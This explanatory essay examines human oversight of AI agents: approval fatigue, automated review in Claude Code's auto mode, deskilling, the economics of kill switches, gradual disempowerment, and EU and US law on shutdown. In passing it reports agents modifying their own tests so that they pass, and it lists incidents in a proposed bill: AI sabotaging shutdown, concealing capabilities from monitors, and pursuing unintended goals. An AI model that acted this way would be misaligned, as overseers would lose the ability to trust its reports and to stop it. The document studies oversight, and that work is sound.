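Most approval prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). Someone who knows the command language can tell which program will run, but often not what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a Python file called setup.py. It looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the file contains. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports the paper analyses. In 80 of them the user had let actions through automatically,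 and in 31 the prompt was uninformative.

Some products also preview an agent's proposed file edits or show its plan for the whole task. These give people more information to judge by, but most approval prompts are for individual commands, which usually come without a preview or plan.

Even a clear approval request covers only one step. Suppose the hiring office asks its agent to prepare the applicants' files for the interview panel. The agent asks to read the applications, then to copy them into one document, then to create a link that opens the document without a password, and then to email the link to the panel's mailing list. The manager approves each request because each is a normal part of the job. But the mailing list still includes a former employee, who now has every applicant's home address. The manager never saw a request to send personal data outside the office, and would have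 refused one.

Separate risks also add up. If each approval carries a 0.2 per cent chance of a serious mistake, independently of the others, the chance of at least one in 200 approvals is

*1 − 0.998²⁰⁰ ≈ 33 per cent*

Few people would knowingly accept a one-in-three risk, but they can reach it through 200 decisions that each seem safe.

### What a 97 per cent approval rate means

Users of Claude Code, a programming agent, approve 97 per cent of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Anthropic's earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93 per cent and attributed the high rate to approval fatigue, in which people stop reading requests because there are so many and nearly all are harmless.

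Anthropic thinks an approval rate of 97 per cent suggests that many users click through by reflex. That may well be true, but the rate alone isn't enough to prove it. If 2 requests in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect supervisor who refused only those would approve 99.8 per cent. Someone who approves 97 per cent refuses 30 in 1,000, and those 30 might include both dangerous requests or neither.

Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents, so they do seem to think about some requests. But a plan gives them more to disagree with, so the difference between 39 and 3 per cent doesn't measure attention either.

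Many people avoid the prompts altogether. In June 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that new users approved everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. The company suggests that trust builds gradually, but adds that manual approval is the default, so some of the increase may come from users changing the settings to suit their preferences.

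### Comparing automated and manual review

In Claude Code's auto mode, a second AI model makes most approval decisions. Some actions, such as reading files, go ahead without a check, and the second model reviews the rest. It sees only the user's messages and the agent's actions, so a persuasive but wrong explanation from the agent can't influence it. If it blocks an action, the agent looks for another way to do the task or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking the user for approval.

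Anthropic says auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested. The published figures come from several kinds of test, only two of which include people.

| What Anthropic measured | Result | Compared with people? |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous commands planted in a study | Auto mode blocked 89%, people 13.6% | Yes |
| Flagged real sessions with serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for | 2.4% in auto mode, 6.3% with manual approval | Yes, but users weren't randomly assigned |
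| Artificial attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company | Misses fell from 12% to 7% after improvements | No |
| 720 attempts to hijack an agent with hidden instructions | None succeeded in auto mode | No |
| 52 real actions that went beyond the user's wishes | An earlier version missed 17% | No |
| 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic staff's agents | An earlier version wrongly blocked 0.4% | No |

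In the study with planted commands, 1,053 paid testers worked on code in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did no harm. The published totals can be used to calculate how often the testers and auto mode made the same mistake.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
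| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the testers or auto mode could have vetoed a command, together they would have stopped 943, only six more than auto mode stopped alone. The testers caught about 5 per cent of the commands that auto mode missed, compared with 13.6 per cent of all commands. People and software apparently tend to miss the same commands, as they did in the face-matching experiment.

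Testers blocked about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The drop fits approval fatigue, although people who approve prompts quickly may also be more likely to reach a fiftieth. The testers had no files of their own at stake, so an engineer looking after a company's live database would probably be more careful. Even so, an overall block rate of 13.6 per cent is very low for commands that Anthropic chose because they were clearly dangerous.

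The comparison of real sessions is weaker evidence. It covers only sessions that Anthropic's safety system flagged, and another model graded the harm. Users also chose their own mode, and those doing riskier work may prefer manual approval. The article doesn't give the flagging rate for either mode. If the system flagged auto-mode sessions three times as often as manual ones, serious harm would be more common in auto mode overall, because 3 × 2.4 = 7.2, more than 6.3.

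In the hijacking test, auto mode could add little protection because, on average, only 0.09 per cent of the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models even with permission checks turned off.

In the earlier version, a fast first check missed 6.6 per cent of the 52 real actions and wrongly blocked 8.5 per cent of ordinary ones. A slower second check cut the false alarms to 0.4 per cent but raised the misses to 17 per cent. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewing model had detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

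Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results, because it sells the agent and says that auto mode makes its models more practical for long unattended tasks. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) warns that companies' own tests often lack independent replication, complete denominators and fair comparisons. The missing flagging rates are an example of an incomplete denominator. The tester study is still good evidence that people under similar conditions approve dangerous commands, but it doesn't establish that auto mode beats a careful expert. Anthropic doesn't claim that it does, and recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

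An experiment without company sponsorship gave a different result. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) had people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 per cent of the actions that went beyond the task. In another group, a model allowed some actions automatically and referred the rest to the person, and this group blocked 53.9 per cent.

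The model had referred all seven to the person, so every failure in the second group came from someone approving an action it had flagged. Automated review does well in Anthropic's tests partly because the software blocks actions itself instead of only flagging them. Yan's participants also blocked far more than Anthropic's testers did. They saw plain descriptions instead of commands, and more than a third of the actions were unrequested, so they weren't looking for something rare. Many of the unrequested actions were mild, such as buying travel insurance for $12, and some participants may have wanted it.

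### What people still decide

When one AI system checks another, people still set the task, can interrupt it and can inspect the result. They can also change the reviewing system's settings, which determine what it treats as trusted, which actions it blocks and what exceptions it makes. But nobody needs to look at an individual action before it happens. Cursor, another maker of programming agents, reports that its automated review mode interrupts the user at least once in only about 7 per cent of chats.

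This arrangement still gives people control in advance and oversight afterwards, but software does nearly all the live supervision. People may also know less about what the agent is doing. They may be told when the reviewer blocks an action, but they get no message when it wrongly allows a dangerous one, so they would have to discover it from the logs or from the damage it caused. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers, of whom only 20 per cent said that they logged or audited their agents' actions.

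Many users won't choose the settings either. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its subscription plans, and the reviewer comes with more than twenty blocking rules. These may well be better than the rules most users would write, but a user who has never read them can hardly explain why the agent was allowed to do something. That makes it hard to meet the tracing condition of meaningful human control. The people at Anthropic who wrote the rules understand them but don't know what a particular office is trying to protect.

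The AI reviewer and the agent may also share blind spots if the same company trained both. Hiding the agent's explanations from the reviewer keeps the agent from misleading it, but doesn't help if both make the same wrong assumption about what the user wants.

### Whether agents wear down their supervisors

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that people become worse at supervising agents by doing it. Users want to finish their own work, but they must also judge whether each of the agent's steps is correct and safe while keeping track of the whole plan. The agent produces material faster than they can read it, so they fall back on quick, habitual judgements. Automation complacency makes this worse, and over months users may also lose the skills they need to recognise a mistake.

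Mitchell and colleagues also worry about a feedback loop. Developers often use people's approvals and ratings to train or evaluate AI systems. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training may favour confident summaries and oversimplified plans, which would encourage users to check even less. This is a plausible prediction, but the paper doesn't document an agent that became harder to supervise in this way.

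Some evidence suggests that people who review AI agents' code before a project accepts it gradually become more likely to approve it. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 11,429 reviews by 400 repeat reviewers. The approval rate rose from 30.1 per cent in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8 per cent in the later half, and reviewers wrote fewer comments as they gained experience. Approval rates for code written by humans in the same projects fell over this period, so the reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general.

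Yu and colleagues think habituation best explains the rise in approval rates, partly because the reviewers whose rates rose most also cut back most on comments. But better code also needs fewer comments, and the agents received updates during the study that may have improved their code. Without a measure of code quality, nobody can tell how much of the increase was justified.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for people to evaluate, whereas people using an agent have to authorise actions in the middle of a plan. They accept that better explanations and logs would help, but point out that people have to pay attention to those too. Anthropic also thinks people stop reading prompts, but its response is to move most of the checking to software. Mitchell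 and colleagues instead want products and workplaces designed to keep people attentive.

### Plans and passing tests as proof

Developers who can't read everything use shortcuts. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced users of programming agents and found that they often treated an agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done. One said he looked at the plan and did not care what the agent did in between. Participants also treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, and some trusted the agent more when they knew little about the subject and were therefore least able to catch its mistakes.

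An agent may depart from its plan, for example after running into an error, and reading the plan won't reveal this. Tests check only what somebody thought to test. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) adds that agents may modify their own tests, which makes a pass even weaker evidence. Relying on plans and tests is still understandable, given how much code agents can produce. The same paper cites a developer whose weekly output had grown from a few hundred lines of code to between 10,000 and 20,000 since coding agents arrived.

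The interviews took place in mid-2025, and 12 of the 17 participants worked at one company, so the findings don't show how common these habits are. In the larger survey by Wu and colleagues, 64 per cent of the 203 developers often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The figure was almost as high, 61 per cent, among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code. Reading the code afterwards doesn't replace checking the actions, because an agent can delete a database or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code it delivers.

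Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers review approvals more closely. Among those aware of security or privacy problems with agents, 70 per cent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 per cent of the others. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to check approvals less closely.

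### Watching and interrupting instead

Experienced users may have good reasons to stop approving each step. Anthropic found that they interrupted Claude Code in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for new users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) The company takes this to mean that experienced users let the agent work and step in when it goes wrong, instead of approving each step. It therefore argues that laws should not require a person to approve every action, and should focus on whether people can monitor the agent and intervene.

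The number of approvals may be a poor way to judge oversight. A person who ignores a hundred routine prompts but notices that the agent has misunderstood the task supervises better than someone who reads every command and misses the misunderstanding. Of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues, 57 per cent said they watched their agents and intervened when needed.

More interruptions don't necessarily mean more attention. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they take on harder tasks, which need more human input. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users leave the agent alone in more than 90 per cent of steps. In Anthropic's data, people most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or corrections (32 per cent), followed by cases where the agent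 was slow, stuck or excessive (17 per cent). Such interruptions help get the task done, but they are poor evidence that people would notice a dangerous command.

Dhanorkar and colleagues found that their participants rarely watched agents in real time, and most never looked at an agent's reasoning on their own initiative. The participants gave their agents small tasks that finished quickly, so they had less reason to watch. Longer tasks give people more time to step in but require more patience. In a small survey reported in *Hedwig* (2026), 11 of 21 experienced users preferred check-ins at key milestones. Such check-ins might work better than constant prompts or constant watching, since users seem to think about plans when an agent presents them.

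Interrupting an agent also does not help if it has already taken an action that cannot be undone. Anthropic estimates that 0.8 per cent of agents' actions through its public interface for developers appear to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent taking 20 actions a minute would take an irreversible one about every six minutes.

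## Loss of skill and dependence on the system

When people stop an AI system, somebody has to do its work by hand or the work has to wait. How well they can do it depends on practice, and they get little practice when the system works well. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described this problem in process plants and aircraft.

### Less practice for harder moments

A designer who considers human operators unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves them the tasks that are too hard to automate. The operators watch the plant while it runs normally and take over when it doesn't. Bainbridge points out that taking over requires more skill than ordinary operation, because something has probably gone wrong and the usual actions may not work. By then the operators are out of practice, because they have spent months watching the process instead of controlling it.

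Physical skills deteriorate without use, especially the fine judgement of how much to adjust a control and when. An experienced operator brings a process smoothly to a new level with a few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct. Bainbridge writes that after a long period of monitoring, a formerly experienced operator "may now be an inexperienced one". When the readings then swing up and down, the operator can't easily tell whether the cause is a fault in the plant or their own corrections.

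Knowledge fades too, because people most easily recall what they use often. Operators also need time to learn what the process is currently doing. In plants run by hand, they might come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for it. Someone who has to take over in an emergency doesn't have that time.

In 1983, many of the people supervising automated plants had once run them by hand, and Bainbridge warned that later generations of supervisors wouldn't have those skills. The same could happen in the hiring office. The first people to supervise the screening software had read applications for years, but colleagues who joined later may never have ranked applications themselves.

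She concludes that the most successful automated systems, which people rarely have to intervene in, may need the greatest investment in training. That would be a problem for anyone who buys automation to save on staff.

### Losing a skill and never acquiring it

*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* distinguishes deskilling, the erosion of an existing skill, from never-skilling, in which AI does the work that would have taught someone the skill. According to *AI as Teammate* (2026), restoring the lost practice should in principle reverse deskilling, which is also easier to notice because the person's earlier performance provides a comparison that someone who never learned lacks.

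To show deskilling, researchers have to test skilled people without AI before and after a period of using it. To show never-skilling, they have to compare how well people who learned with AI and people who learned without it perform unaided.

### Colonoscopists before and after AI

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy, and they used it on some days but not others. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors were highly experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

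Before the introduction, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. Afterwards they did so in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients. The drop of 6 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but the true drop could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 10 points.

The study did not randomise the doctors, and the total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London, quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), thinks the extra workload might explain the result. The researchers also had no record of how long the doctors spent looking. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per colonoscopy hardly changed. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites critics who raise several of these points, and finds the secondary results hard to reconcile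 with a real loss of skill.

The drop was also much larger among the five women doctors, whose detection rate went from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent, than among the fourteen men, whose rate went from 25.2 to 22.4 per cent. By these figures, the five women account for about two-thirds of the missing detections. They started with an unusually high rate, so some of their decline may be a return to normal. Budzyń and colleagues raise the same possibility about the centres that had the highest rates.

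A later trial found no deskilling. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI, and measured how often the doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
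|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The software helped inexperienced doctors while they had it. Their unadjusted rate of finding polyps was higher after its removal than before they had it, but the three doctors who had found polyps most often from the start did most of the colonoscopies in that last phase. The difference almost disappears when the researchers account for which doctor did each colonoscopy.

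This is good news but not conclusive. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with the software than without it, so they may never have come to rely on it. There were only six of them, and the results are compatible with a drop of about 5 points. The inexperienced doctors gained more than a year of general experience during the trial, which could have hidden some deskilling, and two of them did fewer than 20 colonoscopies in the last phase.

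The trials also differed in that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may wear off once the software is gone. That would be reassuring for a hospital that gives up AI for good, but less so for one that shuts it down in an emergency. Its doctors would have been using the software until the shutdown, so their first few days without it would be more like the situation in the Polish study.

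### Learning with AI help

The evidence that AI can keep people from learning is stronger, because several experiments assigned people at random. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) reports a trial with 52 mostly junior programmers who regularly used Python. They had to write two features with Trio, a Python library that was new to them. Some had an AI assistant that could produce the correct code on request, and the others coded by hand.

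In a quiz shortly afterwards, the AI group scored 50 per cent on average and the other group 67 per cent. The gap was largest on questions about finding and explaining faults in code, which someone must be able to do to supervise an AI programmer. The AI group had finished the task about two minutes sooner, but this could be chance. People without AI ran into more errors, and Anthropic suspects they learned from fixing them.

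Quiz scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Twelve people relied on it to write or debug their code, and they averaged less than 40 per cent. Another twelve asked it for explanations or asked only conceptual questions, and they averaged 65 per cent or more. People chose their own approach, though, so the more capable or curious programmers may have asked better questions. The trial was also small, and a quiz taken minutes later can't show what people will remember in a year. Anthropic expects a larger effect from agents that do the whole task.

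Larger experiments had similar results. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) describes one by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues with nearly 1,000 high-school students. Those who practised maths with an ordinary chatbot scored 48 per cent higher than the control group during practice, but 17 per cent lower in a later exam without the chatbot. *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, by Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, reports an experiment with 573 participants, including a control group, in which management consultants were given ChatGPT for data science tasks outside their skills. ChatGPT improved their work, but the researchers found no evidence that the consultants could answer technical questions better afterwards without it.

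Part of the effect may be that people try less hard. In one experiment in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people solved twelve problems with AI help and then continued alone. They solved 57 per cent of the remaining problems, compared with 74 per cent for people who had worked alone throughout, and they gave up more often. However, the final sample had 185 people in the AI group and 120 in the control group. If weaker participants in the control group were more likely to drop out, the true difference is smaller.

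AI doesn't have to have this effect. Bastani's team also tested a tutor designed to make students work through problems, and students who used it did no worse in the exam than the control group. *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance* reports that trainee surgeons who practised stitching with AI guidance did better than a control group even when the guidance was off. Tsipursky mentions a study suggesting that inexperienced employees kept what they had learned with AI's help.

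The evidence supports never-skilling more strongly than deskilling, at least when the AI supplies answers. But most of it covers minutes or weeks, whereas the concern is about effects over whole careers. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why better evidence is scarce. AI companies have millions of records of people using their products but don't know what those people learned, while experiments that measure learning rarely have more than about a thousand participants.

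This means that the hiring office staff who once read applications could probably take over from the system better than headlines about skill loss suggest. The larger problem will come when they retire, because their replacements may never have learned to do the work. Mitchell and colleagues have the same worry about AI agents, whose users may never develop the expertise to step in.

### How dependence weakens a kill switch

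A perfect kill switch is useful only if somebody has good reason to press it. Let *p* be the probability that a system will cause serious harm if it keeps running, *H* the cost of that harm, and *C* the cost of the outage. If a stop would prevent the harm, it is worthwhile when

*p × H > C, or p > C / H*

If $100 million is at stake and an outage costs $1 million, people should stop the system once the risk exceeds 1 per cent. If the outage costs $8 million, they should wait until the risk exceeds 8 per cent.

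Loss of skill can make shutting down an AI system much more expensive. Suppose a company's system does work worth $2 million a day, and the company shuts it down for four days to investigate a fault. The shutdown costs $8 million if nobody can do any of the work by hand, but only $1 million if trained staff can keep seven-eighths of it going.

| Share of the work that staff can do by hand | Cost of the outage | Risk that justifies a stop |
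|---|---|---|
| Seven-eighths | $1 million | 1% |
| Half | $4 million | 4% |
| None | $8 million | 8% |

If an alert puts the risk at 5 per cent, the company with trained staff should stop the system, because it would pay $1 million to avoid an expected loss of $5 million. The company without them should let the system run, because stopping would cost $8 million. Both companies have the same switch and both managers have reasoned correctly, but at this level of risk the switch is useful only to the company with trained staff.

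The thresholds rise further if the stop comes too late to prevent some of the harm. If it prevents only half, they double to 2 and 16 per cent. They also rise if other people would bear most of the harm. A company that expects to pay only $20 million of the $100 million would, on purely financial grounds, accept an $8 million outage only if the risk exceeded 40 per cent.

This calculation is simplified. In a real emergency nobody knows *p* to within a few points, and a company that a $100 million loss would bankrupt should stop sooner than the formula suggests. Outages can also injure people. Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown where it is simple and cheap, but an aircraft in flight needs someone or something to stabilise it. A hospital can't stop treating patients for four days the way the hiring office can stop reading applications.

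Depending on the system can still be worthwhile if the system is valuable enough. But a company that dismisses its trained staff loses its fallback, and it should count that loss as part of the system's cost. In this example, the fallback saves $7 million in every four-day outage, including outages caused by a supplier's failure rather than a safety problem.

### Testing whether people can manage without AI

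Many organisations plan for staff to "switch to manual". A blunt test of such a plan is whether the organisation could run for 72 hours without AI, starting this week, with its current staff. It could run at reduced capacity. A hospital, for example, might postpone routine appointments as long as urgent patients still get safe care.

The hiring office could test itself by revoking the software's password on a Monday morning without warning most of the staff. It would then record

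- how long it takes before someone makes a sound decision by hand
- how often the staff's decisions differ from those of experienced recruiters
- how large the backlog is on Thursday
- how many of the staff have ever worked without the software.

A discussion around a table is cheaper than a drill and can reveal that nobody knows who may give the order or where the old scoring guide is, but it can't show whether people can still score an application. The office should also include staff hired since the software arrived in the drill, because testing only longer-serving staff would hide never-skilling.

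Drills without the AI can do harm if it performs better than the staff. A clinic whose inexperienced doctors find more polyps with AI would probably miss some during a week without it. The clinic can avoid most of these misses by having staff practise on old cases with known answers, though these lack the time pressure of a real outage. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites guidance that training for ultrasound staff should preserve their ability to scan and interpret images unaided, so that they can work safely when the AI is unavailable or wrong. The review also acknowledges that there is no direct evidence yet that these staff are losing skills.

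This concern is older in aviation. Schooling (2026), in *Who's Flying the Plane?*, recalls Warren Vanderburgh, an American Airlines captain who warned nearly thirty years ago that pilots were losing the ability to fly by hand. He called them "children of the magenta line", after the coloured route on the navigation display. Airline pilots now practise emergencies in simulators. *Inner Airmanship*, a pilot's blog, mentions repeated instructions to hand-fly more, but raises the question of whether crews train enough for takeovers they didn't choose. Switching off the autopilot on a clear day maintains manual skill but doesn't prepare pilots to take over unexpectedly.

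Bainbridge suggests that operators take manual control for a short period in every shift, or practise on a simulator if that idea is "laughable". A crude simulator is enough to teach how a process generally behaves, but learning to react quickly and accurately requires a realistic one. No simulator can reproduce a fault nobody has thought of, so she would also train people in general problem-solving strategies. She finds it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then put them in the system "to provide intelligence".

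### Gradual disempowerment

So far the question has been whether one organisation could cope without its AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) considers what might happen if nearly every organisation came to depend on AI in this way. It argues that humanity could permanently lose its influence over the economy, culture and government without any AI system rebelling or even malfunctioning.

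The argument starts from the claim that institutions such as companies and governments serve people because people have influence over them. Some of this influence is explicit, as when people vote, strike or boycott a company. Much of it is implicit, because institutions need people. Shops sell coffee because customers have money to buy it, and most customers have money because somebody needs their work. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse an order.

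If AI does most of this work better and more cheaply, institutions will need people less. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on taxing their citizens and so have less reason to listen to them. Elections might continue, but officials would rely on AI to draft and explain laws. People could still be rich, at least for a time. In the worst case, AI-run businesses would outbid them for land and energy until they could no longer afford necessities.

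Competition drives both the loss of skill and the dependence on AI. A company that insists on close human oversight may lose business to one that doesn't, and governments face similar pressure from rival states. Companies and workers may also stop investing in skills they expect AI to take over, so never-skilling, where people never learn a skill in the first place, could begin before the AI is good enough to do the job.

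A kill switch does little to prevent gradual dependence because there is no obvious moment to use it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as having no single agent or defining event as its cause. Every AI system involved may be doing exactly what its owner asked. An office that switched off its own system would suffer all the disruption of the outage and barely affect the overall trend. The longer it waited, the worse that disruption would be, because each year the staff would forget more of how to manage without the system.

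Earlier technologies also replaced workers, and most people ended up better off. Kulveit and colleagues respond to this objection that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people the more complicated ones, whereas AI may compete with people at nearly all mental work. Their response is convincing only if AI becomes a better substitute for people in almost all work, including jobs that don't exist yet and work where customers want a human.

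People might also notice what was happening and stop it. Kulveit and colleagues answer that economic growth could mask the change, and that companies profiting from AI would use their money to influence politicians and public opinion. These obstacles would make resistance difficult, but they don't prove it would fail. Voters have restrained powerful industries before, and they could still vote in the early stages.

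Kulveit and colleagues think that relying on institutions to check one another, for instance by having the state tax AI profits and share them out, would shift the problem instead of solving it. Citizens who live on state payments have less leverage over the state, and it has more over them. This danger is real but depends on how the payments work. A government can cut a benefit more easily than it can take back shares that citizens already own, although the paper notes that property also depends on the state to protect it.

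*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose their influence. If mass unemployment led to unrest, or if customers could no longer afford what AI companies sell, progress might stall and give people time to respond. *Gradual Disempowerment* partly answers this by arguing that AI could also help a state predict and suppress unrest and that businesses could increasingly sell to one another. Argument alone cannot settle the disagreement, because it depends on how quickly each change happens.

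The argument that AI could gradually disempower people rests on a chain of plausible mechanisms, and nobody has yet measured how far this has gone in any country. Kulveit and colleagues propose some indicators, such as AI's share of the economy, the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and whether laws are becoming too complex for people to understand. Their suggested remedies include compulsory human oversight of critical decisions, higher taxes on AI revenue, and AI delegates that represent people's interests. They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because companies will try harder to get around a limit the more money it costs them, and a country that adopts limits alone may fall behind others.

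## What the law asks of supervisors and who may order a shutdown

Compulsory human oversight is one of the remedies that Kulveit and colleagues suggest for gradual disempowerment. The European Union has already written it into the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems. Those rules depend heavily on what a supervisor can notice, and companies don't have to comply with them yet. American politicians have concentrated on the kill switch instead, and much of the American debate is about who may order a shutdown.

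### The supervisor's stop button

The hiring office's screening software would probably count as high-risk, because employment is one of the areas the Act covers. If the software inferred emotions from applicants' faces, the Act's ban on emotion recognition at work might rule it out. The Act divides duties between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market (here, the software vendor), and the deployer, which uses it (here, the office).

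Article 14 is mainly about the provider. Under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the vendor must supply the software in such a way that the people overseeing it can do five things, so far as is "appropriate and proportionate":

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
- stay aware of the risk of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
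- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output
- intervene, or halt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that leaves it in a safe state.

This list covers much of what Sterz and colleagues think an effective supervisor needs. The first and third abilities provide epistemic access, and the last two provide causal power. But Article 14 requires only that the system enable people to do these things. The vendor doesn't have to show that supervisors catch any particular share of the system's errors.

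The provision on automation bias illustrates the difference. A vendor could plausibly satisfy it with a page in the manual and a notice on the screen, but a similar notice didn't help Skitka's students. An expert quoted in *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, complains that too many people treat human oversight as a panacea and stop worrying once someone is watching the system.

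The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd by camera. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Separate checks may work better than the shared ones in Skitka's experiment, but both people may still mistake one face for a similar one. EU or national law can waive the second check as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can do a lot of harm.

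The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the office, as the deployer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The office must also keep any of the software's logs that it controls for at least six months, and tell applicants that it uses such a system to help make decisions about them.

Article 26(5) comes closest to an order to stop. If the office has reason to think, with or without proof, that the software may present a risk even when staff use it as instructed, it must suspend use and promptly inform the vendor or distributor and the relevant authority. Risks to fundamental rights count, so a pattern of rejecting nearly everyone over fifty would probably be enough.

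A company that weighs only costs will tolerate more risk when an outage would be more expensive, but the duty in Article 26(5) has no exception for expensive outages. However, the duty also gives an office an incentive not to look closely for patterns in its rejections if finding one could force it to suspend its only means of reading applications.

None of this binds the office yet. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), a law firm's summary published on 27 July, reports that an amending law postponed the high-risk rules six days before they were due to apply. The rules for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education and law enforcement now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers start on 2 August 2028. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* lists the same two dates above the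 deployers' duties.

The office will have to work out for itself who stops the software. Article 14 makes it possible for the supervisor to stop it but doesn't oblige them to, and Article 26 puts the duty to suspend on the company as a whole. If a junior recruiter suspects a fault and the office manager disagrees, neither article settles whose suspicion counts as the company's "reason". The articles also set no test for when the office may switch the software back on.

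Outside the company, national market surveillance authorities can order a business to correct, withdraw or recall a risky system after evaluating it. This procedure comes from product safety law. It works reasonably well for a biased hiring tool, but would be far too slow to stop an agent that is emptying bank accounts.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917, 2026) is the most detailed American proposal to have reached Congress. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July. It would require the largest AI companies to be able to shut their systems down, and would let the government order them to do so.

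Under the text before the U.S. Congress, the duties apply to an AI system only if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at market prices, the company offers it to others through a hosted service or similar route, and the company and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The Department of Homeland Security would revise these definitions every year.

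A covered company would have to be able to stop the system from producing output, cut off all users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The department would also consider requiring milder steps, such as slowing the system, disabling one capability or moving customers to a backup or an earlier version.

The government could give an order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds, all of them outside structured testing:

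1. Somebody or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
2. The system does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
3. The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
4. The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

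The Secretary of Homeland Security would make this determination through the head of the federal cybersecurity agency, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The order would have to be proportionate. The company would have to preserve the model's weights (the numbers that define a trained model) and operating data, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The department would verify compliance by audit, inspection or other means, and report to Congress.

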